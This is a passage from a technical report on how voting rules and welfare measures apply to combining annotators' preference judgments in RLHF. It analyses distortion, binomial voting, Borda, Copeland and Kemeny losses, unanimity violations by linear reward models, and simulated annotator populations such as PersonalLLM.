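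Asking each annotator one extra question can reduce welfare loss far more than using a better rule. When all utilities are 0 or 1, Caragiannis and Fehrs ask each annotator for the value of the response at one position in their ranking. If that value is 1, every response ranked higher is also worth 1. The answers reduce average distortion to at most 27, regardless of the number of responses. In the example with 100 responses, the question is whether the annotator's first choice has any value to them, and the answers reduce the ratio to below 2. The method assumes that annotators answer honestly and on a common scale, and the developer must know how often utilities are high.

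### Binomial voting

In *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023) combine worst-case and average-case analysis. They average over utilities but require a guarantee for every possible set of rankings. They argue that the public sees the votes after an election but never the utilities, so a critic could object to a result that looks bad given those votes, even if the rule does well in most elections.

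The average-case results assume that all utilities are independent draws from one distribution between 0 and 1. With two responses, majority vote is the best rule whatever the distribution. With more responses, the best number of points to give each rank depends on the distribution. No rule is close to the best for all distributions, because for some rankings, any response that does well under one distribution does badly under another.

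Binomial voting does not require the developer to know the distribution. With $m$ responses, the response in position $k$ of an annotator's ranking receives

$$\sum_{\ell=k}^{m} \binom{m}{\ell}$$

points. For five responses the points are 31, 26, 16, 6 and 1. Dividing them by 32 gives the chance that at least $k$ of five coin tosses land heads. For a continuous distribution, each utility has an even chance of exceeding the median, so this is also the chance that the response ranked $k$th does so. The rule therefore picks the response that the largest expected number of annotators value above the median.

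Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that binomial voting's expected welfare is at least m/2 times that of the best rule, where m is the median of the utility distribution. For utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, this guarantees a quarter of the best rule's expected welfare. Picking an option at random meets the same guarantee, because its expected utility is the mean of the distribution, which is at least half the median, and no rule can average more than 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that binomial voting uses the rankings well.

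Efficiency is more informative because it measures the gain over a random pick. The original calculations below use the correlation formula for large electorates with five responses and independent utilities.

| Distribution of utilities | Best ranking rule | Borda | Binomial voting | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over a range | 91% | 91% | 91% | 65% |
| Exponential (long upper tail) | 82% | 79% | 78% | 72% |
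| 1 with a 1% chance, otherwise 0 | 22% | 16% | 15% | 22% |

Borda and binomial voting perform nearly the same in all three rows. Plurality does much worse than both when utilities are evenly spread, but it beats them when few annotators value anything, because only first places then give much information about utility. The ranking of the rules can therefore reverse even when the measure stays the same.

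Gonczarowski and colleagues also show that the best rule for one distribution of utilities can do very badly for another that is almost identical. But Borda, which is best when utilities are evenly spread, remains nearly the best for every distribution close enough to an even spread. A developer who knows some percentiles of the distribution can also adjust the binomial points to improve the guarantee.

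### When Borda-like scoring approaches the best response

Pivato proves a more favourable result by allowing one response to have a lasting lead. The rankings can be anything. For each annotator, the model draws one value per response, independently from a distribution with finite variance, and assigns the largest to the first-ranked response, the next largest to the second, and so on. It then multiplies the annotator's values by an intensity factor, drawn independently for each annotator, with the same mean and bounded variance. Neither the drawn values nor the factors may depend on the annotator's ranking.

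The developer gives each rank points equal to its expected utility. As the number of annotators grows, the chance that the winner's average utility falls short of the best by more than any fixed amount approaches zero, because the points are correct on average for each annotator and the individual deviations cancel out.

With three responses and a symmetric distribution, the correct points for each rank are Borda's. With four or more, they depend on the shape of the distribution. For seven responses and normally distributed utilities, the top four ranks should receive 1, 0.56, 0.26 and 0 points, compared with 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 under Borda on the same scale. The bottom three ranks receive the negatives of the top three. In a nearly tied electorate, Borda would still reach 99.6% of the best ranking rule's efficiency. But if one response keeps a small lead under the correct points as annotators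 are added, while Borda's points favour another, the extra annotators don't correct Borda's mistake.

For three responses with independent normal utilities, Borda's efficiency is 85%. This is consistent with the theorem because the loss per person still approaches zero. If the rankings instead favour one response by a fixed margin, efficiency approaches 100%.

The most restrictive assumption is that the intensity of people's preferences is unrelated to how they rank the responses. This assumption fails in the population where 80% prefer A by 1 and 20% prefer B by 6, so Borda picks A, the worse response.

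Pivato also gives a condition that favours majority rules. The condition is that annotators' utilities are independent draws from one joint normal distribution, in which the responses may be correlated but all have different means. A large population then almost certainly has a Condorcet winner, and it has the highest average utility. The Copeland rule and maximal lotteries would pick this response, but Borda might not, because some responses can divide people more than others.

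### A case where the yardstick reverses the ranking

The classic worst-case theory, which predates its use for AI, assumes noise-free rankings and utilities that add up to 1 for each voter. Under these assumptions, plurality has the best worst-case distortion of any deterministic rule, up to a constant factor. With $m$ responses, the plurality winner is the first choice of at least $1/m$ of voters, each of whom gives it a utility of at least $1/m$. The winner's average utility is therefore at least $1/m^2$, so plurality's distortion is at most $m^2$. Borda and all Condorcet methods have unbounded distortion.

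For example, three equally large groups might rank four responses A, B, C, D; C, B, D, A; and D, B, A, C. B, which every group ranks second, wins the Borda count and beats each rival by two groups to one. Plurality picks A, C or D instead, because no group ranks B first.

| Utilities from first to last place | Average utility of B | Average utility of A, C or D | Distortion of Borda's pick | Distortion of plurality's pick |
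|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.33 | Unbounded | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.33, 0.17, 0 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1 | 3 |

The first row determines the worst-case ranking, but it requires voters to break ties in B's favour or give B a negligible utility. Utilities like those in the second row are more typical of simulations, where Borda does much better than plurality.

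The reversal depends on measuring the worst case as a ratio, which makes Borda's pick infinitely worse than plurality's. Borda's pick is safer if the measure is the largest possible welfare loss. With each voter's utilities still adding up to 1, Borda's pick can lose at most 0.33 on these rankings, while plurality's can lose up to 0.44. Plurality loses the most when it picks A and the first group values all four responses equally, the second values C, B and D equally, and the third values only D.

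Gölz and colleagues consider the classic ratios unreasonably high and some of the resulting recommendations unnatural, such as plurality, which few theorists favour. They assume noisy choices to avoid these results while keeping the worst-case approach. Caragiannis and Fehrs object more generally that a worst-case measure gives full weight to a damaging population even if it almost never occurs, so it may not explain why some rules work well in practice.

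The argument for using the worst case is that an average requires a utility model, which comparisons can't confirm. Gonczarowski and colleagues describe assuming independent, identically distributed utilities as the main limitation of their own work, because some options are better than others and people's opinions of similar options are correlated. The populations that cause large losses in the proofs also have some basis in reality, as in the college-grant example, which is difficult because a small group has a great deal to gain.

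Developers combine votes on many thousands of prompts, so a rule's good choices can make up for its bad ones. This is a reason to judge rules by expected loss. But a simulated average is reliable only if the simulated prompts resemble the real ones. If real minorities often have stronger preferences than the majority, and the model draws preference intensities independently of rankings, the simulation will underestimate the loss on every prompt where those stronger preferences matter.

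## Judging rules by something other than average utility

Suppose one response is worth 2 to every annotator, while another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Both have an average utility of 2, so they would score the same in a simulation that measures welfare loss. Halpern and colleagues use this example to introduce measures that favour the first response. One is Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities. With two annotators, it is 4 for the first response and 3 for the second. An egalitarian measure, the utility of the worst-off annotator, is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. Calculations in this section without a named source are original to this report.

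Changing the measure can reverse a simulated result even if the utilities, votes and picks stay the same. In the example of the short, medium and long summaries, the medium summary gives every type of annotator a utility of 1, while the others each give two of the three types a utility of 0. The medium summary is therefore the worst choice by average utility and the best by both other measures. Borda and majority labelling pick it at a choice sharpness of 1 but not at 0.5.

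| Choice sharpness | Pick | Efficiency, average utility | Efficiency, worst-off annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Short or long | 100% | −50% |
| 1 | Medium | −200% | 100% |

Nash welfare gives the same percentages as the last column. In the hidden-type environment, Borda also has no loss by either measure, because sceptics get nothing from the response it rejects, however much enthusiasts would gain from it. But Borda doesn't always protect the worst-off. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, it picks a response worth 0 to one of the three voters, although another response is worth 0.9 to everyone.

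The best rule for a given utility model also depends on the measure of welfare. Apesteguia and colleagues show that the best points rule for the worst-off annotator is the best one for average utility, shifted towards voting against the worst response. Suppose that utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two annotators rank three responses. Both rank B second, while one ranks A first and the other ranks A last. A and B each have an expected average utility of 0.5, and Borda ties them. But the worse-off annotator can expect 0.37 from B and only 0.24 from A, so a rule meant to help the worst-off should give second place more than half the points of first place.

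The main argument for adding up utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to justify average utility as the target of RLHF. The theorem assumes that individuals and society all rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank prospects by the sum of utilities.

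The worst-off measure conflicts with these assumptions. Suppose a language model chooses at random between two responses, one worth 1 to the first annotator and 0 to the second, the other worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Each annotator is indifferent between this lottery and a response worth 0.5 to both. But the lottery always leaves one of them with 0, and anyone who prefers the certain response for that reason rejects the last assumption.

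### What the utilities have to mean

The three measures require different things of the simulated utilities. Average utility requires the gaps between utilities to be comparable across annotators, so multiplying one annotator's utilities by a positive constant can change the best response, but adding a constant to them can't. Under Nash welfare, adding a constant can change the best response, but multiplying by a positive one can't. In the seven-annotator example, halving the last annotator's utilities changed the best response from C to B by average utility, but C stays best by Nash welfare because every response's product is halved. Adding 3 to each of the last annotator's original utilities leaves the order by average utility unchanged but makes B the best response by Nash welfare.

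The worst-off measure requires utility levels to be comparable across annotators, since it depends on whether one annotator's 2 is worse than another's 3. The distances between levels don't have to be meaningful, because applying the same increasing transformation to everyone's utilities leaves the order unchanged.

These requirements rule out some common utility models. Nash welfare makes no sense with utilities drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, because utilities of −2 and −3 have the same product as utilities of 2 and 3. The worst-off measure depends on panel size. With utilities drawn from a bell curve, the lowest of 10 is typically about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 1,000 is about 3.2 below. A low quantile, as used in the tests of distributional reward models, is less sensitive to panel size.

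Both alternative measures, like low percentiles, depend on utility levels that comparisons don't reveal. If we add 2 to both utilities of each annotator who prefers the first response in the opening example, that response is worth 2 to half the annotators and 4 to the rest, and the second is worth 3 to everyone. Every comparison stays the same, but both measures now favour the second response.

Halpern and colleagues are more optimistic about richer data. Under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator identify the mix of annotator types, which lets the developer optimise any welfare measure. But this result relies on linear models, in which utility is a weighted sum of known features, so each annotator's zero point is fixed by assumption. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes how Zhong and colleagues learn a separate reward for each party and then train a policy for average,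 Nash or egalitarian welfare. For Nash and egalitarian welfare, someone also has to choose each party's zero point.

### New losses that imitate voting rules

Some simulations leave out utility and check whether a training method follows a particular voting rule. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose two training losses, one for the Copeland rule and one for the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the votes. Let $\Delta$ be the reward gap between two responses, and let $y$ be 1 if the annotator chose the first and −1 otherwise. The losses are

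$$L_{\text{Kemeny}} = \sigma(-y\Delta/\tau), \qquad L_{\text{Copeland}} = -y\,\tanh\left[b\left(\sigma(\Delta/\tau) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2.$$

When $\tau$ is small, the Kemeny loss is close to 1 for each vote the rewards contradict and close to 0 for each vote they match, so the total is roughly the number of disagreements. In the Copeland loss, $b$ sets how quickly the curve levels off, and $\lambda$ penalises large gaps.

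The researchers simulated 5, 7 or 9 responses with four kinds of preferences: a clear order, a sharper order, near-ties and majority cycles. They fitted a free reward for each response, using either Bradley-Terry or one of the new losses. They checked whether the top response was the Copeland winner and how many pairs the fitted ranking ordered differently from the Kemeny ranking. A second experiment mixed votes from hidden contexts with different utilities. They report that the Copeland loss finds the Copeland winner when majorities are stable, and that the Kemeny loss comes much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley-Terry does.

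These tests can show only that each loss matches the rule it was built to match. An and colleagues never calculate welfare, although they could have done so from the utilities in their second experiment. Matching a rule can also lower welfare. In the population where 80% prefer A by 1 and 20% prefer B by 6, a method that perfectly matches either the Copeland or the Kemeny rule chooses A, even though B gives higher average welfare.

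Minimising the Copeland loss doesn't always give the Copeland ranking. If the curve becomes a sharp step and the penalty is negligible, the loss is −1 for each vote the rewards match and 1 for each vote they contradict, so minimising it minimises disagreements with the votes and gives the Kemeny ranking. If the penalty is large, it keeps the gaps between rewards so small that the curve is nearly straight over that range, and the fitted rewards follow the Borda score.

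The Kemeny and Borda rules can both put the Copeland winner last. Suppose 52% of annotators prefer A to each of B, C and D, but 80% prefer E to A. Suppose also that 60% prefer each of B, C and D to E, and that 55% prefer B to C, 55% prefer C to D, and 55% prefer D to B. A wins three contests, the most of any response, so it is the Copeland winner. The Kemeny ranking puts A last because contradicting the three narrow majorities for A adds fewer disagreements than contradicting the one large majority against it. A also has the lowest Borda score. Tests with a Condorcet winner can't reveal this problem, because the Copeland and Kemeny rules then agree on the winner.

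Bradley-Terry's ranking was far from the Kemeny ranking even when the responses had a clear order. If the vote shares come from a single set of utilities, the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rankings are all the same, and Bradley-Terry should recover them with enough data. Its poor results may therefore be due to the number of labels or the training settings rather than the voting rule.

### Sixty simulated raters in three groups

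*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) measures fairness by how accurately a reward model predicts each group's choices. The researchers simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed answers and one technical answers, and raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The researchers trained one reward model on everyone's choices, then sorted the raters into three clusters and trained a separate model for each cluster.

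| Group | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst group | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The researchers conclude that averaging lets majority preferences dominate. But the three groups were the same size, so the experiment had no majority. Testing the claim would have required varying the group sizes.

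There is also too little data to support the fairness result. The test set contained a quarter of the raters, which gives about 80 comparisons per group if the groups were evenly represented. With so few comparisons, three groups with identical true accuracy would typically show a gap of about nine points by chance, and a gap of 15.9 points or more about one time in ten. The study therefore can't establish that the gap shrank. Estimating the difference between two groups to within five points would take about 700 test comparisons per group.

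The 21-point rise in overall accuracy is too large to be chance, but averaging may not explain it. A single model that followed the majority on every pair would agree with at least half the votes. The single model here did no better than a coin toss, probably because it had 768 inputs and only about 730 training comparisons. Another problem is that the clustering sorts raters by the responses they preferred, and Gopinadh and colleagues don't describe setting aside any of the test raters' choices for sorting. If they sorted and tested on the same choices, the accuracy they report for the separate models is too high.

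Even a reliable accuracy figure would be a poor measure of welfare, because it counts mild and strong preferences equally. Using separate models also means that preferences must still be combined later if everyone has to receive the same response.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

An axiom is a condition that a rule must satisfy for every possible set of votes. It is defined using only the votes, so it requires neither a utility model nor the assumption that utilities are comparable across people. Worst-case distortion also avoids choosing a utility model, but it still makes that assumption. The weakest common axiom is unanimity (also called Pareto optimality), which requires a rule to rank one response above another if everyone prefers the first. Bradley-Terry training satisfies unanimity when it fits a separate reward for each response, but can violate it when the reward depends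 on features that responses share.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a response's detail and clarity, and annotators compare responses A, B and C without error. D is a new response that nobody has judged.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 75% of annotators | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Utility for the other 25% | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
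| Fitted reward | 2.27 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 0 |

Every pair among A, B and C splits 75 to 25 in the same direction, so the best fit spaces their rewards evenly. A and B differ only in detail, so detail must account for the whole gap between them. Detail also accounts for all of the equal gap between B and C, so clarity gets no weight. The model then ranks D below C, although everyone prefers D.

Adding comparisons with D to the training data would correct this error. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a wide range of other convex losses, can violate unanimity even when the data contain every pair. If D in the example is replaced with a near-copy of C with detail 0.99 and clarity 0.01, everyone slightly prefers the copy, but a fit to all six pairs still ranks it below C. The copy differs so little from C that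 the vote between them hardly affects the total loss, so the other pairs determine the weights. The paper also proves that every linear rule based only on majority directions violates unanimity for some votes, so majority labelling doesn't solve the problem.

More flexible models can fail too. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extend the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. They conjecture that it also holds for transformers. They also prove that a linear reward satisfies unanimity if the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, but a developer could get closer to them by reweighting comparisons.

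In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) counted violations in real data. In each of 500 group deliberations, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. A linear Bradley-Terry reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous pairs and 22.71% of the pairs with a smaller majority. Their method, which penalises such reversals directly, reduced these figures to 0.44% and 1.72%. Each method was evaluated on the rankings it was fitted to, so the results don't show how it would handle new statements.

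### What a violation costs

Counts of violations don't measure how much utility anyone loses. In the example with the near-copy, each annotator loses 0.01 from ranking it below C if the developer has to choose between the two. The ranking causes no loss if A is available, because the model correctly ranks A first and A has the highest average utility. A method with fewer violations could still lead to a greater loss of welfare.

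The two kinds of violation in the deliberation data also differ in their implications for welfare. If everyone prefers one response to another, choosing the less preferred one lowers average utility, the utility of the worst-off annotator and, when utilities are positive, Nash welfare. This can be called a mistake without a utility model, which is needed only to measure its size. Overruling a three-to-two majority, however, may raise welfare. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that following the majority is always desirable, because a tiny shift in opinion around 50% can then switch the reward from one group's preferences to the other's. They also note that unanimity becomes rare with many raters, and consider it more relevant when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, replace voters.

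Several rules may also satisfy the same axioms, which leaves a choice among them. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the voters at random into two halves, applying each acceptable rule to both, and choosing the rule whose two results agree most. This needs no utility model, but it can choose a rule that is consistently wrong. In the 80/20 population, two random panels of 50 almost always agree under majority vote, which picks the worse response. When the panels average accurate scores instead, they agree only 69% of the time, although each picks the better response 81% of the time. In a competition that scored rules by a fixed welfare function, the method reached 99.71% of the utility of a rival designed for that function. Without the score of a random ranking, this percentage doesn't show how much of the possible gain the method achieved.

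Berker and colleagues give another reason to choose rules by a formal method, which makes it harder for someone in power to change the rule for their own benefit. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 rankings of three options, where Borda picks C, instant runoff picks A, and a Condorcet method called ranked pairs picks B. Someone who chose the rule after seeing the rankings could get any of the three results.

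Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose rules by principles and process as well as by results. They expect a principled method to be fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted. The developer must decide who the stakeholders are, which of them to ask, and whether experts' judgments should count for more. Conitzer and colleagues recommend making the process transparent and accountable.

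They also consider whether a rule rewards dishonest feedback. Suppose one evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3, while two others give it a 6. If the developer averages the ratings, the first evaluator can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. The median stays at 6, and no evaluator can bring it closer to their own opinion by misreporting.

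## Utilities taken from human ratings or from language models

Most of the simulations so far use invented utilities. Researchers could instead take utilities from records of what people said or chose, as election researchers did with survey ratings of politicians, or from AI models that stand in for people. The calculations and worked examples below are original unless a source is named.

### Predicting what a larger group would say

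In their study of Thai crowdworkers, Kagrecha and colleagues used the scores of a few people from an input group of 20 to predict the scores of an output group of 19. The scores ran from −5 to 5.

The baseline, regularised averaging, pulls the distribution of the few scores available for a question towards the typical distribution across all questions. The alternative, a small neural network, learns from other questions how each person's scores relate to the output group's. For each level of the scale, regularised averaging uses only whether a score is above or below that level, while the network also uses how far away it is.

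The network needed 54% fewer people than regularised averaging to predict the full distribution of 11-point scores, compared with 44% fewer for five-point scores. With losses like those used to train reward models, the reductions shrank to 36% and 29%.

Training the network also requires scores from the output group. In an example from the paper, regularised averaging uses 20 people on each of 10,000 items, or 200,000 scores. The network uses 14 people per item plus another 20 on each of 1,000 training items, or 160,000 scores in total, which is 20% fewer.

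The method estimates what a large population would report, not its welfare. In the population where 80% prefer A by 1 and 20% prefer B by 6, a perfect prediction of people's choices would be that 80% choose A, even though B gives higher average welfare. Making a small panel as informative as a large one would slightly increase majority vote's welfare loss there, because the vote would choose A more often.

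The scores also can't serve directly as utilities. For example, one question asks how comfortable people feel discussing politics with relatives at holiday gatherings. A score of 4 measures the respondent's comfort, but doesn't show how good any available option would be for them.

### Utilities fitted to each person's choices

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), comes closer to measuring welfare. The researchers used existing records of choices about which patient should receive a kidney, which organisation should receive donated food, whom a car should spare in a trolley problem, and which chatbot response is better. They described each option by 5 to 20 features, such as a patient's years on the waiting list. They fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, with utility as a weighted sum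 of the features.

The researchers measured welfare as the gain over a coin toss between the two options, so a method loses a share of the possible gain equal to 100% minus its efficiency. They reported this loss for random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen person decides. The third column shows the average gap between the majority's and minority's vote shares, and the last shows how often the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting.

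| Choices about | Loss under random dictatorship | Majority's average lead | Accuracy on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The losses also apply to RLHF in a special case. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF gives everyone the same expected welfare as random dictatorship if people choose without error, all label each pair equally often, and the model faces the same pairs when in use. This happens because the fitted model reproduces the vote shares on average instead of always giving the more popular answer. A model trained to give the highest-reward answer nearly every time would behave differently.

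The figures don't show whether majority vote would do better than random dictatorship. Majority vote would lose nothing if the majority always favoured the better option. It could lose at most twice as much as random dictatorship, because when the majority favours the worse option, a randomly chosen person also picks it at least half the time. The study also can't distinguish Borda from Copeland, since every choice has only two options.

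Choosing chatbot responses by RLHF, by random dictatorship or even by maximising average utility left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. Setting a minimum welfare for each person could prevent this, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose.

### What the fitted model adds to the choices

The linear form lets the researchers estimate a person's utility for options that person never saw. To test the linear form, they added a squared term for each feature, so that each extra year on the waiting list, for example, could matter more or less than the one before. The squared terms improved predictions on both measures only for kidneys. If the true utilities include the squared terms, acting on the linear ones loses 1.1% of the possible gain for kidneys, 0.9% for food, 1.7% for trolley problems and 4.0% for chatbot responses.

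The choice of features may matter more. The chatbot study describes each response by 15 features. If none of them captures whether an answer mentions a grant for low-income students, the fitted utilities can't show that a minority needs this information. Random dictatorship fails badly when a majority with weak preferences opposes a small group with strong ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues report that their data generally lack this pattern, but some such groups may be missing because the features can't describe what they care about.

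The Bradley-Terry fit also determines how utilities compare between people. Someone who chooses one option over another 95% of the time is treated as having almost three times as much at stake as someone who does so 73% of the time, although the first person may only be more careful. If a weighted sum matches every choice a person made, the fitted utilities stay finite only because the researchers penalize large weights, so the penalty helps determine how much that person counts. In the kidney and food data, the researchers find that people mostly agree about the direction of their preferences but differ in strength, which is more affected by how consistently each person chooses.

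The trolley results are the least reliable. On new choices, the fitted probabilities had an average log loss (a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes) of 1.005, which is worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% every time. The 41.8% loss is probably too high, because errors in the fitted weights can make people appear to disagree more than they do, and a randomly chosen person's errors affect the outcome more than errors averaged over everybody.

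"Welfare" also has an unusual meaning in three of the domains. For example, people choosing between kidney patients are judging what should happen to others, so average utility measures how well a decision fits their moral views, not the patients' own welfare.

### Annotators made from reward models

In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) simulated a large population of users from ten reward models' scores for eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts. Each user has ten weights that add up to 1, and the user's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its ten scores.

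The researchers drew each user's weights on the ten reward models from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. A very small $\alpha$ puts nearly all of a user's weight on one model, while a large $\alpha$ makes every user weight the models about equally, so all users have nearly the same preferences.

The value of $\alpha$ can determine whether majority vote picks the better response. Suppose nine reward models score response A one point above B, and the tenth scores B ten points above A. The models have equal average weight at every $\alpha$, so in a large population B is always better by an average of 0.1 points. At $\alpha = 0.05$, which Zollo and colleagues used in their main experiments, only about 18% of users prefer B, so the majority picks the worse response. Once $\alpha$ exceeds about 3, most users prefer B. The reward-model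 scores are real data, but the designer still chooses how preferences vary across the population.

Reward models' scores also have no common unit. If we halve the tenth model's scores, its rankings stay the same but A becomes the better response. Anyone using such scores to rank rules therefore has to choose a common scale for the ten models, and that choice can change the result.

### Do simulated annotators disagree as people do?

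Another way to simulate annotators is to give a model a description of a person and ask which response that person would prefer. Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated PersonalLLM users with 500 such personas. A majority of personas preferred the same response on about 90% of prompts, while a majority of PersonalLLM users did so on only about half. At least five of the eight responses were each preferred by at least one PersonalLLM user on roughly 60% of prompts, compared with 30% for personas. The comparison includes no human votes on the same responses, so the greater variety among PersonalLLM users doesn't show that they are realistic.

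To compare their simulated users with people, the researchers had the users answer opinion-survey questions. The answers scored 0.839 for similarity to those of the US population, where 1 is a perfect match. This was higher than any language model scored in the study that introduced the test, but scores on this measure don't differ much between models. Across 16 demographic groups, PersonalLLM scored 0.81 to 0.84, and ada, an early OpenAI model, scored 0.79 to 0.83. Matching survey opinions also doesn't show that the users disagree realistically about chatbot responses. Zollo and colleagues present the users as a challenging test for new methods and don't claim that they closely resemble people.

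Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that models and people disagree in different ways. Skywork, a large reward model, gave its preferred response an average 84% chance of winning on pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice, and a 76% chance on pairs that most annotators called a tie. A simulated annotator based on such a model would have fairly strong preferences where most people have none. Language models used as judges also consistently picked a winner on pairs that divided human annotators.

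*PRISM-X* (2026) uses a better design for testing simulated people, in which each real participant has a simulated twin. GPT-4o plays the twin, based on the participant's demographic details and self-description. In one condition it ranks the four conversations the participant had with different chatbots, and in the other it holds its own conversations before ranking the chatbots. This design can show whether a twin puts the chatbots in the same order as the person, but not whether the gaps between the chatbots are equally large for each of them, because both give only rankings.

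Researchers have mainly used these populations to test personalisation. *PAFO* (2026), for example, tests personalised reward models on 100 PersonalLLM-style users with 20 samples each. Such tests measure how well a system serves each user separately, so they don't compare rules for choosing one response for everyone. Fang and colleagues also used PersonalLLM, but they measured accuracy rather than welfare loss. Comparing majority labelling, Borda and score averaging by welfare loss on PersonalLLM would be informative only if the comparison covered several values of $\alpha$ and several ways of scaling the scores.

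### What one comparison per person can show

Developers can also ask annotators questions that reveal more about their utilities. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per person is enough to identify the response with the highest average utility, but only under strong assumptions. Each person's utility must be a weighted sum of known features. The developer must be able to produce pairs of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. The squares of each person's weights must add up to 1, so that everyone's weights have the same overall size.

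Suppose that each person judges one pair, whose difference in features points in a random direction $q$. Let $Q(q)$ be the share of people who prefer the response that lies further in that direction. The average of everyone's weights is then

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_q\,[Q(q)\,q],$$

where $c$ is a known constant that depends only on the number of features. To see why, consider one person judging pairs in every direction. The directions this person favours fill half of the space, centred on the person's own weights, so their average points the same way as those weights. It has the same length for everybody, which is why the method needs to assume weights of equal size.

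In the college-admissions example, let the two features be information about the grant and writing style. The 20% of users with low incomes care only about the grant, with weights of 1 and 0. The other 80%, who have high incomes, slightly dislike reading about it and care mostly about style, with weights of −0.16 and 0.99. The average weight on grant information is positive, $0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 0.16 = 0.072$, so including the information raises average utility, although 80% would vote against it if nothing else differed. Comparisons that also vary the style reveal this, because high-income users accept the information in exchange for slightly better writing, while low-income users won't give it up for any improvement in style.

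The result depends on assuming that both groups have equally large weights. If the low-income users' true weights were all less than 64% as large as assumed, leaving the information out would be better, even though every comparison would stay the same.

### Two comparisons, or one graded comparison

One comparison per person can't show how unequally a response affects people. For example, half of one population may want long answers and half short ones, while half of another wants formal answers and half informal ones. Both populations would split evenly between a long formal answer and a short informal one, and also between a long informal answer and a short formal one, so one such comparison per person can't distinguish the two populations.

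If each person judges both pairs, the two populations are easy to tell apart. Everyone in the first chooses either two long answers or two short ones, while everyone in the second chooses either two formal answers or two informal ones. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of weights in their model, even when choices are noisy.

Asking each person one graded question can achieve the same. Suppose the developer shows people two answers that differ only in length and asks whether they strongly prefer the long one. Half say yes in the population divided over length, and nobody does in the one divided over formality. This works only if everyone has the same threshold for calling a preference strong, so differences in how people use a scale become a problem again. Datasets such as MultiPref already record whether a preference is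 slight or significant, but the proof requires pairs that cover every combination of features, and the datasets' developers didn't choose pairs for that purpose.

### Best-of-three choices and response times

Asking people to pick the best of three responses also reveals patterns that pairwise comparisons can miss. If half the annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and nobody picks B as the best of the three. Pairs also split evenly when all six rankings are equally common, but then a third of annotators pick B. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that best-of-three choices identify essentially everything about a model of hidden utilities, under suitable conditions on the model's structure.

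Without such conditions, a best-of-three choice still gives only ordinal information. In the first population, annotators who never make mistakes would give the same answers whether B is worth nearly as much as each person's favourite or hardly more than their last choice.

Response times may help to measure the size of the gap. Halpern and colleagues note that the time an annotator takes can carry information about intensity that the choice itself discards. In a common psychological model, evidence for one option builds up at a speed proportional to the utility gap, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. If the fluctuations are equally large for everyone, the model gives

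$$\frac{2P - 1}{\text{mean decision time}} = \frac{\text{speed of evidence}}{\text{threshold}},$$

where $P$ is the chance of choosing the preferred option. Suppose that two annotators each choose A in 90% of repeated comparisons, but one decides four times as fast. The model then implies that the faster annotator's evidence builds up twice as quickly. We can interpret this as a utility gap twice as large only if a given gap speeds up both people's decisions equally. With chatbot responses, the developer would also have to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent reading.

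### Comparing one person's utility with another's

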